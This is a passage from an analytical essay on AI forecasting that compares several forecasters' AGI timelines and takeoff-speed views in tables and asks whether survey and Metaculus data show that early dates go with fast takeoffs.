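|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 10 | 53% | 38% |
| 25 | 74% | 61% |

Alexander therefore gives a one-in-four chance that the new idea will come within three to five years, about as soon as many believers in language models expect AGI. By the same formula, there is a 26% chance that an advance as large as the transformer will take more than 25 years. His argument is a good reply to anyone sure that AGI is far away, but it gives no reason to be confident that AGI is near. The timing also depends on how large the missing idea is and whether one will be enough.

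He considers the objection that researchers find the easy ideas first. He answers that fields usually attract more people as they grow, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI research has grown at an unprecedented pace.

Alexander's essay supports two views of takeoff. He points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. Companies now have the computers, so they could quickly train a model the size of a human brain with a method invented in 2030. People who believe in a hardware overhang would expect a jump. But he also predicts that companies will turn to new methods only when language models stop improving, and that progress will then continue from the same level at the same rate, so a new paradigm would produce no jump. A forecaster can therefore agree with Byrnes that language models will not reach AGI, but disagree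 with him about both when AGI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be.

### Short timelines with slow takeoff

Cotra's essay for Planned Obsolescence describes the opposite exception, people who expect AGI very soon but expect it to change the physical world slowly. She suspects that many people who aren't worried about human extinction hold this view. To compare views, she imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop things like batteries, materials and robots. She then asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the past 20 years, these fields would make in each following year.

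| View | What follows full automation of scientific thinking |
|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | AI improves itself far beyond human ability within months, then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days |
| Slow takeoff | AI has to automate chip production and other physical work too, but the world becomes unrecognisable within years |
| No takeoff | Research speeds up modestly, or just avoids slowing down |

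Cotra thinks most sceptics hold the last view. All three groups start with the same AI in the same year, but these sceptics disagree with the other two about the returns to intelligence in the wider economy. Those returns affect how fast Cotra's kind of takeoff will be. They have much less influence on when AI can do the cognitive work, because a sceptic can expect a brilliant AI scientist to arrive in 2028 and still be waiting for laboratory results in 2035. A belief in high returns in the wider economy is therefore unlikely to be what underlies both forecasts.

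Cotra offers no data on how many people combine these views, and some may only appear to hold both because they use "AGI" for a weaker system. She says in a footnote that a slower takeoff probably goes with a later date for the full automation of science. She fixed the date in her example only to isolate the disagreement about speed.

John Carmack, who programmed the video game *Doom* and now runs the AGI company Keen Technologies, might seem a clearer exception. In one interview, he said that the brain uses techniques that no existing AI has, but that an AI with the abilities of a toddler didn't look out of reach. At that point, he said, engineers, developmental psychologists and scientists could study and teach it. According to one listener's summary of a podcast, he doesn't expect a fast takeoff.

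Carmack and Byrnes both think that AI should learn more as the brain does, but they seem to differ about what happens after the key insight is discovered. Carmack imagines a large group of people teaching a childlike AI, while Byrnes expects training from "birth" to adult ability to take perhaps a couple of weeks. Their disagreement about speed probably doesn't come from how many insights they think are needed. If teaching takes years, a key insight can lead to a slow takeoff.

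The evidence that Carmack has a short timeline is weaker. One observer described his goal as a childlike AGI, raised in virtual reality, within five years, but this is a goal rather than a forecast. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes a talk in which he presented a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. He used the robot's difficulties to explain why he was still working on fundamental unsolved problems.

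### Comparing the forecasters

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was at least a decade away and that companies were exaggerating what AI agents could do (Fortune, 2025). He is often cited as a sceptic about short timelines, but his late date doesn't by itself show that he expects a slow takeoff. The table compares him with seven other forecasters who have explained their views.

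| Forecaster | Date | Speed | Missing insights | Bottlenecks and returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2025 | AGI in 5–25 years | 0–2 years from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligence | A fairly simple core | Little slows AI after the discovery |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2025 | Under 4% by 2030 from current work; median about 2075 | No length given | Several, number unknown | AI speeds up the search for ideas only modestly |
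| Demski, 2025 | About 50% by 2029 | No length given, but the milestone includes fast self-improvement | None that needs a once-a-century discovery | AI can accelerate AI research |
| Alexander, 2026 | 25% chance of a new paradigm in 3–5 years, if AGI needs one | No length given | Possibly one | Existing computers would let a new method grow quickly |
| Karpathy, 2025 | AGI in 10 years or more | None given | None specified | None specified |
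| Lifland, 2025 | Automated coder in mid-2032 | 60% chance of superintelligence within 3 years of that | None needed in his model | AI improves software and helps make chips |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI able to do all cognitive tasks in 2043 | About 50% for under 3 years from 20% of tasks to 100% | About a 6% chance of a large jump near human level | AI speeds up research |
| Erdil, 2025 | All remote work in about 20 years | 10% chance of a brief tenfold software acceleration within 10 years | Not his main reason | Experiments, data and other work limit research |

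Only Byrnes, Lifland and Davidson give both a date and a length of takeoff, and each measures takeoff between different milestones. Byrnes expects the fastest takeoff, but Lifland gives the earliest date.

These forecasters' views on missing insights don't match their forecasts in the way the key-insight premise implies. Byrnes expects a fast takeoff because he thinks a large idea is missing, but he also expects AGI later because that idea has yet to be found. Benson-Tilsen expects AGI late because he thinks ideas are missing, but he doesn't state a takeoff speed. Demski and Lifland expect AGI earlier without relying on a large discovery.

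The forecasts in the table match views on bottlenecks more closely than views on key insights. Demski and Lifland think AI can speed up its own development, and they have early dates and expect rapid progress. Erdil and Benson-Tilsen think research depends on things that AI can't easily supply, and they have later dates. Byrnes is the main exception. He expects a fast takeoff because he sees few obstacles after the discovery, but his date isn't early because he doesn't think language models will do much to speed up the discovery itself.

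This pattern is weak evidence because the list was picked partly for its exceptions and so can't show how common they are. The forecasters have also read and argued with each other, so they are not independent cases. With eight rows and several gaps, one or two different choices could make another premise look best.

### What surveys can show about the pairing

Only a survey that asks the same people when AGI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be can show whether short timelines and fast takeoff are commonly held together. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields agreed to publish their answers to a survey. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033 and humanity a 25% chance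 of going extinct or permanently losing power before 2100.

Respondents with earlier dates tended to give higher estimates of this risk. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. For a random sample of 59 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.48 to just above zero. None of the published questions was about takeoff speed.

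How much risk forecasters expect is a poor proxy for how fast a takeoff they expect. If expecting a fast takeoff had a correlation of 0.5 with expecting high risk, the survey's result would allow a correlation between date and speed anywhere from −0.96 to 0.71, where a negative number means that earlier dates go with faster takeoffs. The result is therefore compatible with the usual pairing, no pairing or the reverse.

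The choice of respondents could also have distorted the result. People who expect AGI in a century rarely become leaders in AI safety, and those who do may be unusually pessimistic about other things, which would make it harder to detect a link between early dates and high risk. The middle half of the respondents' dates ran from 2031 to 2036, and such a narrow range also makes a correlation harder to detect. One critic complained that the organisers had invited many people from the same intellectual circle and given them influential essays to read beforehand. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably formed their views earlier.

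The closest thing to a direct test is still Heninger's rough check of AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which he saw no correlation between timelines and takeoff speed. No published survey seems to report a correlation coefficient for the two forecasts, so the claim that they usually go together is based mostly on people's impressions of their colleagues.

A survey would not have to be large to detect a strong link. Researchers would need about 58 answers for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.36, as in the invented example of a single premise. The summit survey had almost exactly that many. A correlation of 0.2 would take about 190 answers, and one of 0.04 would take about 4,900.

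Forecasts from the website Metaculus can't settle the question either. A user there, casens (2021), asked how long superintelligence would take to follow a weak form of AGI in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. In October 2025 the estimate from 332 forecasters was 32.6 months. On another question, about 1,700 forecasters expected weak AGI in September 2027. Collectively, then, the forecasters expected weak AGI soon and a takeoff of nearly three years. We can't tell from these figures whether the people with the earliest dates expected the shortest gap, and many people may have answered only one of the questions.

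A third Metaculus question, which comes closer to what a good survey would need, asked how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived in different periods. The 104 forecasters gave a 40% risk for arrival between 2025 and 2029, and 29% for arrival in the 2030s. Since each person can answer for every period, the format measures how an individual's estimate of danger depends on the date. Forecasters could also estimate the length of takeoff for each period and say when they expect AGI. Their answers would show whether each person expects a faster takeoff if AGI arrives sooner, and separately whether people who expect AGI sooner also tend to expect a faster takeoff.
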